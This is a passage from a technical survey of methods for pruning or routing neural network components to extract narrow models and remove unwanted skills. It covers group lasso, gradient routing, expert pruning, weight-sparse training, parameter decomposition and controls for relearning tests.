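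Engineers often train networks with a squared penalty on the weights, but this shrinks components without emptying them. Suppose the target task alone would give a component a norm of r₀, and changing the norm to r raises the loss by ½(r − r₀)². The table shows where the norm settles under each penalty:

| Norm with no penalty | Squared penalty (0.5 × r²) | Group lasso (0.5 × r) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
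| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The squared penalty halves both norms. Its slope is r, so it shrinks a component less strongly as the component gets smaller. The group lasso's slope is 0.5 at every size. The first component is useful enough to the task to keep a nonzero norm under the group lasso, but the second is not, so its norm falls to zero. All of its weights are then zero, so pruning can delete the whole component without changing the network's output. Penalising the absolute value of each weight separately would also produce zeros, but they could be scattered through the matrices.

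Michaud and colleagues trained the parity networks on {0,1,2} for 10,000 steps with λ = 0.001, then measured the ablation scores again and pruned. They could now remove more neurons while keeping {0,1,2}. Brief training on {3,4,5} no longer restored any of the {3,4,5} skill, no matter how few neurons they had removed, so that skill was probably gone before pruning began.

### Penalty or narrow training data?

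That experiment applied the penalty while training the networks for 10,000 steps on {0,1,2} alone, and this training might have erased {3,4,5} even without the penalty. Michaud and colleagues compared the penalised networks with the originals, but they report no control networks trained for the same 10,000 steps without the penalty.

The hand-built network with 21 neurons shows that the penalty can cause forgetting by itself. On examples of {0,1,2}, the nine neurons for switches 3, 4 and 5 always output zero, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to their weights. Training on {0,1,2} without a penalty would therefore never change them, but the group lasso would steadily shrink them to zero. In a trained network where the two families share neurons, ordinary training on {0,1,2} also changes weights that {3,4,5} depends on, which may cause some of the forgetting.

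The choice of data also matters, because the penalty treats all skills alike. If the training data included both skills, the penalty could even push them into the same neurons. Suppose one skill needs weights with a norm of 3 and the other needs different weights with a norm of 4. In separate neurons they add 7 to the penalty, but in the same neuron they add only 5.

A penalty that encourages separate groups of neurons doesn't necessarily separate skills. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attempt to train networks into clusters that interact little with one another. This made the circuits smaller but did not make the clusters specialise more by task.

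### The group lasso on Llama

Michaud and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on Python files for 70,000 steps with each of three penalty strengths. Removing neurons from the resulting models raised the loss more gradually than in the original model, but their loss was slightly higher before pruning. Each run took about three days on one A100 GPU, and recovery training after pruning took up to another day. They judged it more efficient overall to prune the original model and retrain it, as they did in their main comparison.

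That judgement is about compression. Nobody has checked whether the penalised Llama models lost other skills, as the parity networks did.

The effect would probably be weaker there. An example of {0,1,2} never uses switches 3, 4 and 5, but Python files contain English comments and text about many subjects. Training on these files would protect much of the model's general language ability and some of its other knowledge.

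### Routing each skill to its own region

A developer who trains a model from the start can choose where a skill should go. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by multiplying the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask value of 1 lets the network learn from the example as usual, and a value of 0 blocks that learning. The network still uses all its parts to make predictions. If unwanted examples can update only one region, deleting that region after training should remove what the network learned from them.

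They tested this on a 28-million-parameter transformer trained on children's stories. The unwanted fifth of the data consisted of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. The procedure had three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the network from random weights. For chosen words in the unwanted stories, reduce or even reverse learning in the original parts of those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of it.
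3. Delete the extra neurons, then train very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

The natural comparison for gradient routing is data filtering, which trains a new network without the unwanted examples. When every unwanted story was labelled, filtering resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted skill than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 unwanted stories. However, gradient routing had a higher loss on the stories to keep, and that loss grew with the amount of data routed.

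### Why routing tolerates missing labels

Suppose a network's prediction on unwanted examples is a + b, where a is in the region that will be deleted and b is outside it. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. Labelled examples update only a, and unlabelled ones update a and b equally. If half the examples have labels, a changes twice as much as b, so training ends with a = ⅔ and b = ⅓. Deleting the region leaves a prediction of ⅓. If the labelled examples are filtered out instead, training b on the unlabelled half alone brings it to 1.

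Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the region can handle a kind of text, it reduces the error on unlabelled examples too, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. Absorption requires the region to be active on those examples. Cloud and colleagues saw none in DEMix, an older design that runs only one module per layer for each text.

Absorption can also extend beyond the labelled topic. Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream in a 303-million-parameter model, and "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became strongly associated with that dimension.

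In their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the skills separated less cleanly. They routed 20 virology terms to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts related to bioweapons, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The loss increased more on biology than on web text only after they had repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. An increase of 0.18 raises perplexity by only about 20%, so the model kept much of its ability to predict the biology texts.

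### When the rest of the network depends on the region

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found that one reason deletion can do so much harm is that the remaining neurons have learned to work alongside the deleted ones. The aim was to make models forget passages that appear many times in the training data. In one experiment, repeated stories could update only one set of neurons, and all other stories could update only the rest. Even before any deletion, the model was much worse than an ordinary one, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the neurons trained on the repeated stories made it worse still, and this harm grew as training went on.

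An alternative method lets shared neurons learn from all text and gives each repeated passage its own small set of neurons, which are off for all other text. Details of one passage tend to fade from the shared neurons while the model trains on others, but they persist in the passage's own neurons. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the passage-specific neurons closed over half of the gap in loss between repeated and new passages, and general performance matched that of ordinarily trained models. In smaller tests, the method still worked when up to 10% of the passage labels were wrong.

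This probably wouldn't work as well for a skill such as virology. A memorised sentence fades from the shared neurons because few other texts reinforce it, but every virology paper would reinforce the skill. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the idea to large numbers of separate facts.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, train the rest of the network to manage without the region. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three groups of examples differently:

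- On examples labelled as unwanted, the whole network runs, but only the region learns.
- On a sample of examples that are clearly wanted, the region is off.
- On all other examples, training proceeds as normal.

The first experiment trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. The region to be deleted was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from all 144 million. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

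In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and treating biology as the unwanted subject. They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 38% less training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
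|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

(The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the same compute on fewer subjects and so saw more general text.)

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it removed only modestly more than filtering out only biology did, and it lost far more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking still offers the better trade-off, because at any given loss on those subjects, the masked model had less biology knowledge.

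The removal was also hard to reverse by retraining. Retraining took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's loss on biology after masking, and 325 or 350 after filtering. It took only 50 after RMU, a standard unlearning method that alters a finished model. These results all measure loss in small models, which were too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

### Larger models and several removable skills

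Roland and colleagues tested a related method, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module to every MLP layer for each field that a developer may want to remove. In the main experiment, with 800 million parameters, the fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text from a field always updates that field's module, but updates the shared weights only half the time. The modules are off during training on most ordinary text.

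After training, the developer can switch off any combination of modules. One training run therefore replaced five separate runs, each with a different field or no field filtered out of its training data, and gave similar results.

Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. With labels on only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed fields and filtering scored 0.85. Routing was clearly better at removing knowledge of those fields, but the model still kept much of it.

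Even perfect separation can't remove what a model learns from the retained data. In a smaller test on children's stories, filtered models scored 0.78 on story topics excluded from their training data, and GRAM scored 0.77. Stories about aliens and stories about deadlines share most of their language, so a model can learn to predict one kind largely by training on the other.

A simpler method, which trains a model on the general data alone and then a separate LoRA adapter for each field, did about as well when all the labels were present. With half the labels missing, it scored 0.85, no better than filtering. It got worse when several adapters were active together. The evidence for GRAM is also weaker for larger models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each size from 2 billion parameters up, and the 5-billion-parameter model's score on retained virology was out of line with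 the rest, which they attribute to its training settings.

None of these methods extracts a small specialist model. The deleted regions are too small to shrink the model much, and a GRAM module can't run without the shared weights. DEMix modules are more self-contained, but when Roland and colleagues tried DEMix on the children's stories, it scored only 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep, apparently because each module had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data.

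### Training with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make all skills easier to separate, without choosing any in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many dimensions.

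Gao and colleagues then used learned masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python. The string circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The circuits could do their tasks with everything else in the model fixed at its average value, and deleting them badly damaged performance on those tasks.

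Small circuits are easier to cut out, but they can still share parts. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. Deleting these parts would also cut the other 32 connections, some of which probably serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues also found that in more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other jobs.

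Individual weights may have clearer roles in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one by one, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that pruning can assemble a circuit the original model doesn't use. Pruning to about 30 parts even produced a model that followed a nonsense rule, predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and Drori pruned using only sentences in which the names had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits simply chose the opposite of the second name's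 gender, so they failed when both names had the same gender, although the original model usually got those sentences right. Drori blames the pruning step, not the sparse training. A small model extracted this way can therefore work on the examples used for pruning but fail on slightly different ones.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this overhead "terrible" and describes having to train new models as a downside.

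One way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activations. In early tests, changing how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's answer. The bridges help researchers study the ordinary model, but they don't make its neurons easier to prune.

### What each method requires

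| Method | Starting point | Training | Examples needed | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | Trained model | 70,000 further steps for Llama | Target task only | About 1 billion parameters |
| Gradient routing | Random weights | Full run, with some loss of retained ability | Some labelled unwanted text | 0.7 billion |
| Selective gradient masking | Random weights | Full run, with a 5% penalty on general knowledge | Some labelled unwanted text | 0.25 billion |
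| GRAM | Random weights | Full run at ordinary cost | Some labelled text for each removable field | 5 billion |
| Weight-sparse training | Random weights | 100–1,000 times the ordinary compute | None before pruning | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

A middle option is to apply gradient masks while continuing to train an existing model. *LACUNA* (2026) does this to put personal details in known sets of weights, so that researchers can check whether unlearning methods find those weights. This controls where new knowledge goes, which is a different problem from moving a skill the model already has.

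Of the methods in the table, only the group lasso can narrow a model that someone has already downloaded. It also needs no list of unwanted skills, since it shrinks whatever the target data don't use. That would be an advantage for removing a rare and dangerous skill that the developer hasn't thought of, which routing would leave in the shared weights. But the only evidence that the group lasso removes skills comes from the parity networks. A direct test would be to train two copies of Llama on Python for the same number of steps, one with the penalty and one without, then prune both and measure how quickly each relearns something unrelated to Python.

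## Removing experts, features or weight subcomponents instead of neurons

If a neuron serves both Python and an unwanted skill, no ranking of neurons can separate the two. The problem may therefore lie in the choice of unit more than in the greedy rule. Researchers have tried at least three other units:

| Unit | What the score measures | What deletion removes | Does the model shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
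| Expert | How much the model uses it on the task | A whole block of weights | Yes |
| Learned feature | Its estimated effect on one prediction | One term in a sum, while the model runs | No |
| Weight subcomponent | Whether the output depends on it | One piece of a weight matrix | Only if few pieces remain |

Only expert pruning has produced standalone narrow models, and there is little evidence about which other skills those models lost.

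### Cutting a translator out of a general model

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with a group of small MLPs called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts and takes a weighted average of their outputs. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and uses four per layer for each token. Deleting an expert removes its weights and its row in the router's matrix, so the router picks from the remaining experts.

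Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, removed experts from GPT-OSS-20B to turn it into a translator. They scored each expert by its routing mass, which is the average weight the router gives it over all tokens. An expert that the router picks for a quarter of the tokens, with a weight of 0.4 each time, has a routing mass of 0.1. They measured routing mass while the model translated English into German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, then deleted the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. They kept more experts in layers where the routing for English and the other language differed most. Apart from that adjustment, the method is one-shot greedy pruning applied to experts instead of neurons.

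The table shows translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over translation into and out of English for five languages. The retrained models learned from 10,000 translations by the original model.

| Experts removed | Parameters | Quality without retraining | Quality after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 billion | 0.942 | – |
| 50% | 11.4 billion | 0.930 | – |
| 62.5% | 9.0 billion | 0.896 | – |
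| 69% | 7.8 billion | 0.859 | 0.904 |
| 75% | 6.6 billion | – | 0.902 |
| 87.5% | 4.2 billion | every output failed | 0.871 |

Three of the five languages (Russian, Spanish and Mandarin) were not used to choose the experts. Without retraining, their scores fell in much the same way as those of the two languages that were. Martin and colleagues conclude that the model uses shared components for translation, not a separate set of experts for each language pair. However, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin are all widely used, so scores might fall further for rarer languages.

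As a control, they deleted the experts with the highest routing mass first. Quality collapsed sooner than with random deletion, and sooner still when they also kept the fewest experts in the layers where they had previously kept the most. They take this as a sign that many of the retained experts are necessary for translation, not just sufficient, although they did not remove each one separately. The control shows that the ranking is informative, but it does not show that these experts are specific to translation, because the experts used most during translation may be heavily used on every task.

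Removing 75% of the experts reduces the GPU memory GPT-OSS needs from 42 GiB to 15 GiB. The amount of computation per token stays the same because the model still uses four experts per token. Someone who just wants a small translator has better options, such as TranslateGemma-4B, which was trained specifically for translation and scores 0.945 with 4.3 billion parameters.

Martin and colleagues tested only translation, so their model may still have many other skills. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that, after scoring the experts of GPT-OSS models on general text, about half could be removed without lowering performance, and the pattern was similar across subjects. Many experts may therefore be redundant, in which case deleting half of them need not remove any skill.

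### What a coding specialist loses

In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using scores from a mixture of 70% coding and 30% general text. The pruned model solved 89.6% of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises, compared with 89.0% before pruning. On MBPP+, a second set, the share solved fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Perplexity rose by only 2% on code, the target task, but by 131% on general chat.

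The perplexity results suggest a narrow model, but perplexity is weak evidence of what a model can do. When Jha removed a random half of the experts instead, the model's perplexity on code was 4.82, better than the full model's 5.38, yet it solved only 31% of the HumanEval+ problems. Michaud and colleagues found that random and attribution pruning tied, but they measured only loss on Python, so they could have missed a similar difference, although their models had been retrained and Jha's had not.

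Much of the lost general ability was also easy to recover. With three quarters of the experts removed, perplexity on general chat rose from 5.2 to 30.9. Jha then froze the remaining experts and retrained the router and other shared parts on 1,863 of the original model's answers, mostly about code. This took under three hours and lowered perplexity to 9.4.

Pruning was also a worse way to save memory than storing the full model with fewer bits per weight, except at very small sizes. At about three bits per weight, the full model took 17.1 GB and scored 77.5% on MBPP+, while the half-pruned model at eight bits took 19.8 GB and scored 72.8%.

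### Which experts to remove

The choice of score matters no less for these units than for neurons. Jha compared routing mass with REAP, a score that also accounts for the size of an expert's output. With half the experts removed, REAP was slightly better on Qwen, but a Gemma model solved 76.2% of the HumanEval+ problems when pruned with REAP and 89.0% when pruned with routing mass. With three quarters removed, routing mass failed completely on Qwen and REAP failed completely on Gemma. Jha does not explain why the better score differs between the models.

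Scoring experts on wanted and unwanted skills together did much worse. Jha divided each expert's importance on coding by its importance on general text and kept the experts with the highest ratios. At 50% removal, the Qwen model solved only 20.1% of the problems. Experts that matter a lot for everything have ratios near 1, so this rule deletes them, along with basics such as syntax and formatting. Pochinkov and Schoots used a similar ratio to remove programming ability. It is safer when only a few highly specialised parts have to be removed. Extracting a narrow model requires removing far more, including parts that the target task needs.

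Jha also tried to measure importance by switching off random halves of the experts, which could in principle reveal how experts work in combination. After 2,000 pairs of runs, the results were mostly noise. When Jha split the data in two and used each part to pick the 64 most important experts in each layer, the two lists shared 16.7 experts on average, compared with 16 expected by chance.

*FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2027) compares eleven methods of shrinking mixture-of-experts models, including its own, which subtracts an expert's output from the residual stream and measures how much the stream changes after the next normalisation step. For example, if the stream holds 6 and 2, removing a contribution of 3 and 1 halves both numbers, and normalisation cancels that change completely. Removing −1 and 3, a contribution of the same length, leaves 7 and −1, and normalisation does not cancel that change.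 The method computes the actual change instead of estimating it from a slope, so it avoids the error that makes attribution scores unreliable for the residual stream.

The table gives accuracy for three of the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B. HC-SMoE merges similar experts, while the other two delete them.

| Experts removed | Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) |
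|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.9% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| 25% | FN-Prune | 74.4% | 71.4% | 81.7% |
| 25% | MoE Pathfinder | 73.6% | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| 25% | HC-SMoE | 63.7% | 64.4% | 86.8% |
| 50% | FN-Prune | 61.4% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| 50% | MoE Pathfinder | 61.1% | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| 50% | HC-SMoE | 41.2% | 56.4% | 59.6% |

At 50% compression, MoE Pathfinder keeps much more general knowledge than HC-SMoE but preserves arithmetic less well. So two models of the same size, cut from the same original, can lose quite different skills even though nobody chose which to remove. Deleting half the experts with FN-Prune reduced the model from 57 to 30 GiB.

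FN-Prune scored the experts on Wikipedia text. *OMP-MoE* (2026) scored the same model's experts on mathematics, and with half of them removed, the model solved 89.8% of the GSM8K problems, slightly more than the full model. The pruning methods also differ, but the text used for scoring probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Experts are mixtures too

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside experts by the size of their contribution to each layer's output and took the top 6.25% for each kind of text, such as code or medicine. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Randomly selected sets would share about 6%.

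This is some of the most direct evidence that different domains use largely different neurons, although it comes from measuring the size of the neurons' contributions, not the effect of removing them. The neurons for one domain were spread over experts that also served other domains, so deleting a whole expert can damage several skills at once, just as deleting a shared neuron can.

Results are mixed on whether pruning neurons inside experts works better than removing whole experts, as it should if experts are mixtures. With a quarter of the neurons removed, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 71.9% over eleven tests, against 69.0% when REAP removed a quarter of the experts. With half removed from Qwen3, neuron pruning got 52.7% and REAP got 60.8%. The text used for scoring mattered more than whether neurons or experts were removed. When Zhou and colleagues scored Qwen3's neurons on five domains of free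 writing instead of all eleven domains, the half-pruned model's result on a set of Python exercises rose from 0.6% to 63.4%.

Without retraining, expert pruning has worked at higher sparsity than the neuron pruning of Llama-3.2-1B, where the loss on Python rose quickly even at low sparsity. But the models also differ in size and design, so these comparisons can't show that experts separate skills better than neurons do.

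### Deleting a feature without deleting weights

Interpretability researchers often replace neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network trained to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature. A transcoder uses features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also add to the outputs of later MLP layers.

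Features can separate skills that neurons mix. In the earlier example of superposition, feature A turns on one neuron, feature B turns on another, and feature C turns on both. A program can compute the amount of C as ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) and subtract it from both outputs. If C is present, the outputs go from 1 and 1 to 0 and 0, so the next layer detects nothing. If only A or B is present, nothing changes. This removes C but makes the model slightly larger, because A and B still use both neurons and the model now also has to run the program that finds C.

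Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, present a framework for pruning the features of cross-layer transcoders. They used it on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, the model that Michaud and colleagues pruned. The score for a feature at one position in a prompt is an attribution score:

score = Σ (change in activation × output direction) · gradient, summed over the layers it adds to

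The change in activation is the difference between a feature's activation on the prompt and on an altered version of it. For each prompt, the method keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features.

On the task of naming the recipient in a sentence, 100 features chosen this way reproduced Llama's predictions about as well as roughly 4,000 features chosen at random from those active on the prompt. This leaves far fewer features to interpret, but they still reproduce the model poorly. Even 200 features recovered only 43% of Llama's preference for the correct name over the wrong one.

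Greedy selection has the same problems with features as with neurons. When Chen and colleagues replaced features one at a time, only about 255 per prompt in Llama had any effect, because others compensated for the loss. For features just below the cutoff, they therefore added a second step that measures how much a pair of features achieves beyond the sum of their separate effects. This recovered a feature that detects words starting with "J", which scored too low by itself but made a later feature for given names more reliable. With the extra step, 50 features did as well as 75 without it, but the advantage was gone by 200 features.

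The framework is meant for choosing which features are worth interpreting, and it deletes no weights. It also selects a new set of features for each prompt. A standalone model would need one set that works for every prompt in the task, plus the transcoder's weights to compute those features.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a skill in the weights instead of the activations. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

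W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the layer's input with a vector v, then multiplies a second vector, u, by the result. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of one piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first piece responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. Deleting the second piece removes the response to the difference, but both neurons remain and all four weights are still nonzero.

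A network can still shrink if it keeps few enough subcomponents and stores each one as two vectors. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.36 million weights, and each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, so storing the subcomponents saves memory only if fewer than 615 remain.

*AI Engram* (2026) describes the first version of this method as highly sensitive to its settings and not scalable. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to apply such a method to a complete language model, a small one with 67 million parameters. Their training does three things together:

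1. It adjusts the pieces so that their sum stays close to the original weights.
2. It trains a second network to estimate how much each piece matters for each token, with a penalty for every piece that matters.
3. It switches off the unimportant pieces, fully or partly, and penalises any change in the model's output. Some combinations are random, and an adversarial search picks others to do as much damage as possible.

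The third requirement is stricter than requiring that all the unimportant pieces can be removed at once. Under it, two contributions that cancel, such as the earlier 3 and −3, both count as important. This makes sense for explaining what the network does, but someone who wanted a small network would delete both.

The model ended up with about 10,000 weight subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Most prompts, even simple ones, involve hundreds. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents that mattered for each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

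To explain a single prediction, they froze the pieces and searched for the smallest set that still produced it. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "lost". Six pieces alone raised this to 90%, and the same six also worked for "The lady lost her crown". But when an adversarial search partly switched on some of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search that accounted for this interference kept 150 pieces.

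Bushnaq and colleagues regard the set of six pieces as misleading because it leaves out most of the computation behind the prediction. They suggest that the same problem affects much of the earlier work with learned masks. The objection is weaker for a narrow model, since the deleted pieces would stay off. The more serious limitation is that these six pieces predict only one word in one kind of sentence.

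For "The prince lost his crown", the search kept 160 pieces, 95 of which were also among the 150 kept for the princess, at the same positions. Closely related predictions therefore share most of their pieces even in this finer division of the network. Removing one prediction while keeping the other would depend on the pieces that differ, such as those that encode that a princess is female.

A single weight subcomponent can sometimes control a behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. They chose this example because a few subcomponents seemed to be used only for emoticons. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects than this edit.

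Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to build a standalone narrow model. One way to build one would be to collect the pieces that matter across many Python examples and delete the rest. In principle, the third training requirement makes this possible, because adding pieces that one example doesn't need should not change the model's output on that example. The researchers are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for that, since a longer adversarial search could still change the output drastically. The combined set might also be large if, as with neurons, different tokens need different pieces.

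## Testing which skills were kept and which were lost

A low loss on Python files doesn't show that a pruned model has lost its other skills, because Python files rarely test them. It doesn't even show that the model can still program, since Jha's randomly pruned model predicted code well but failed most of the programming problems.

Michaud and colleagues tested their digit classifiers and Llama models only on the target tasks. Finding out what else such models can do takes four measurements, and each needs a control.

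### Four measurements and their controls

1. The target task, on new examples and in the form people will use. For a Python model, this means running the programs it writes.
2. Related skills that the target task relies on, such as arithmetic or following instructions in English.
3. The unwanted skills, with questions in several formats.
4. The unwanted skills again after a relearning test, which is brief training on examples of the skill.

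The control for the first three is a network of the same size with components removed at random, followed by the same recovery training. If both networks lose the same skills, the cause is the number of components removed rather than the choice of components. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam repeated their random pruning with a second random selection, so their result is less likely to come from a lucky draw.

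The relearning test needs a different control: a network that never had the skill, trained on the same examples for the same number of steps. Any network tends to improve at what it trains on, so improvement alone is weak evidence that a skill survived. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers trained from scratch without one of ten classes got 0% on test images of that class. After the paper's relearning procedure, they got 12% to 54%, depending on the class, and 33% on average. Without this control, a researcher who saw a pruned network relearn to 33% might conclude that a third of the skill had survived, even though a network that never had the skill can score as high.

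A network with random weights is the simplest control, but it can make a pruned model seem to have kept a skill it lost. A pruned language model that still knows English will learn chemistry faster than a random network would, even if none of its chemistry survived. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter control, a network trained on the same data with only the unwanted material left out. Few people could afford to train such a version of Llama. A cheaper substitute would be to teach the pruned model invented facts of similar difficulty and compare how quickly it learns those with how quickly it learns the chemistry.

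### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone prunes a model for Python and tests it on three other subjects with four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%. They then train a separate copy of the pruned model on each subject for 100 steps, and do the same with control networks that never learned the subject. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Subject | Original model | Pruned model | Pruned model after 100 steps | Control after 100 steps |
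|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 70% | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Law | 70% | 25% | 65% | 35% |
| Welsh grammar | 25% | 25% | 35% | 35% |

The pruned model performs at chance on all three subjects. Pruning removed the chemistry skill, since the model now learns chemistry no faster than a network that never had the skill. It only disrupted the law skill, most of which returns within 100 training steps. The original model never had the Welsh skill, so pruning did not remove it, but distinguishing this case from chemistry requires testing the original model as well.

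A comparison with random pruning could still change the interpretation. If a randomly pruned network scored the same on chemistry, the skill would still be gone, but not because of the attribution scores.

The result also depends on the learning rate and number format used in the relearning test. A very low learning rate can make a disrupted skill appear to be gone, so Lee and colleagues tried several rates and reported the highest score. Number format matters because developers usually release models with 16-bit numbers, and rounding to 16 bits can erase small changes to the weights. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used 32-bit numbers to retrain a model on Perl, a programming language they had tried to remove. In their gentlest test, 82% of the recovery disappeared when they evaluated the model in 16-bit form. At higher learning rates, which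 produced measurable recovery, nearly all of it remained. Rounding therefore doesn't prevent relearning, but it can hide recovery in a weak test.

### Some abilities break before others

Heavy pruning damages abilities very unevenly, even when nobody is trying to choose between them. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed MLP neurons from Llama-3.2 models using only the range of each neuron's incoming weights, with no task examples at all. These are the scores of the base model with three billion parameters before and after losing 40% of its neurons:

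| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (guessing gets 25%) | 56.1% | 25.9% |
| Arithmetic problems | 26.8% | 1.8% |
| Instruction following | 9.4% | 16.5% |

Instruction following rose to 174% of its original score, but the original score was very low. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the only model Martra tested that had been trained to follow instructions, the score fell from 36.4% to 14.6% with 40% of the model's neurons removed. Martra suggests that pruning removed what the instruction training had added and left the base model's ability intact.

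Another explanation is that a badly damaged model scores about 14% on this test by accident. With 60% of the neurons removed, the base and Instruct versions of the smaller model both scored 13.7%, and the base version's perplexity on ordinary text had risen from 12 to 323. A model in that state is unlikely to have been following instructions better than before.

In the same experiments, pruning also raised the smaller base model's score on a test of truthfulness, probably for a reason unrelated to ability. The score rose from 37.7% to 46.6% under a rule that adds up the probability on all the true answers, but only from 23.4% to 23.8% under a rule that checks whether the model's top choice is right. Martra's explanation is that pruning spreads the model's probability more evenly over the options, which raises the score under the first rule.

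Removing whole layers gives a similar pattern for arithmetic. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Scores for arithmetic and function calling (writing a correct request to another program) fell to 7% or less of their original values in all four models.

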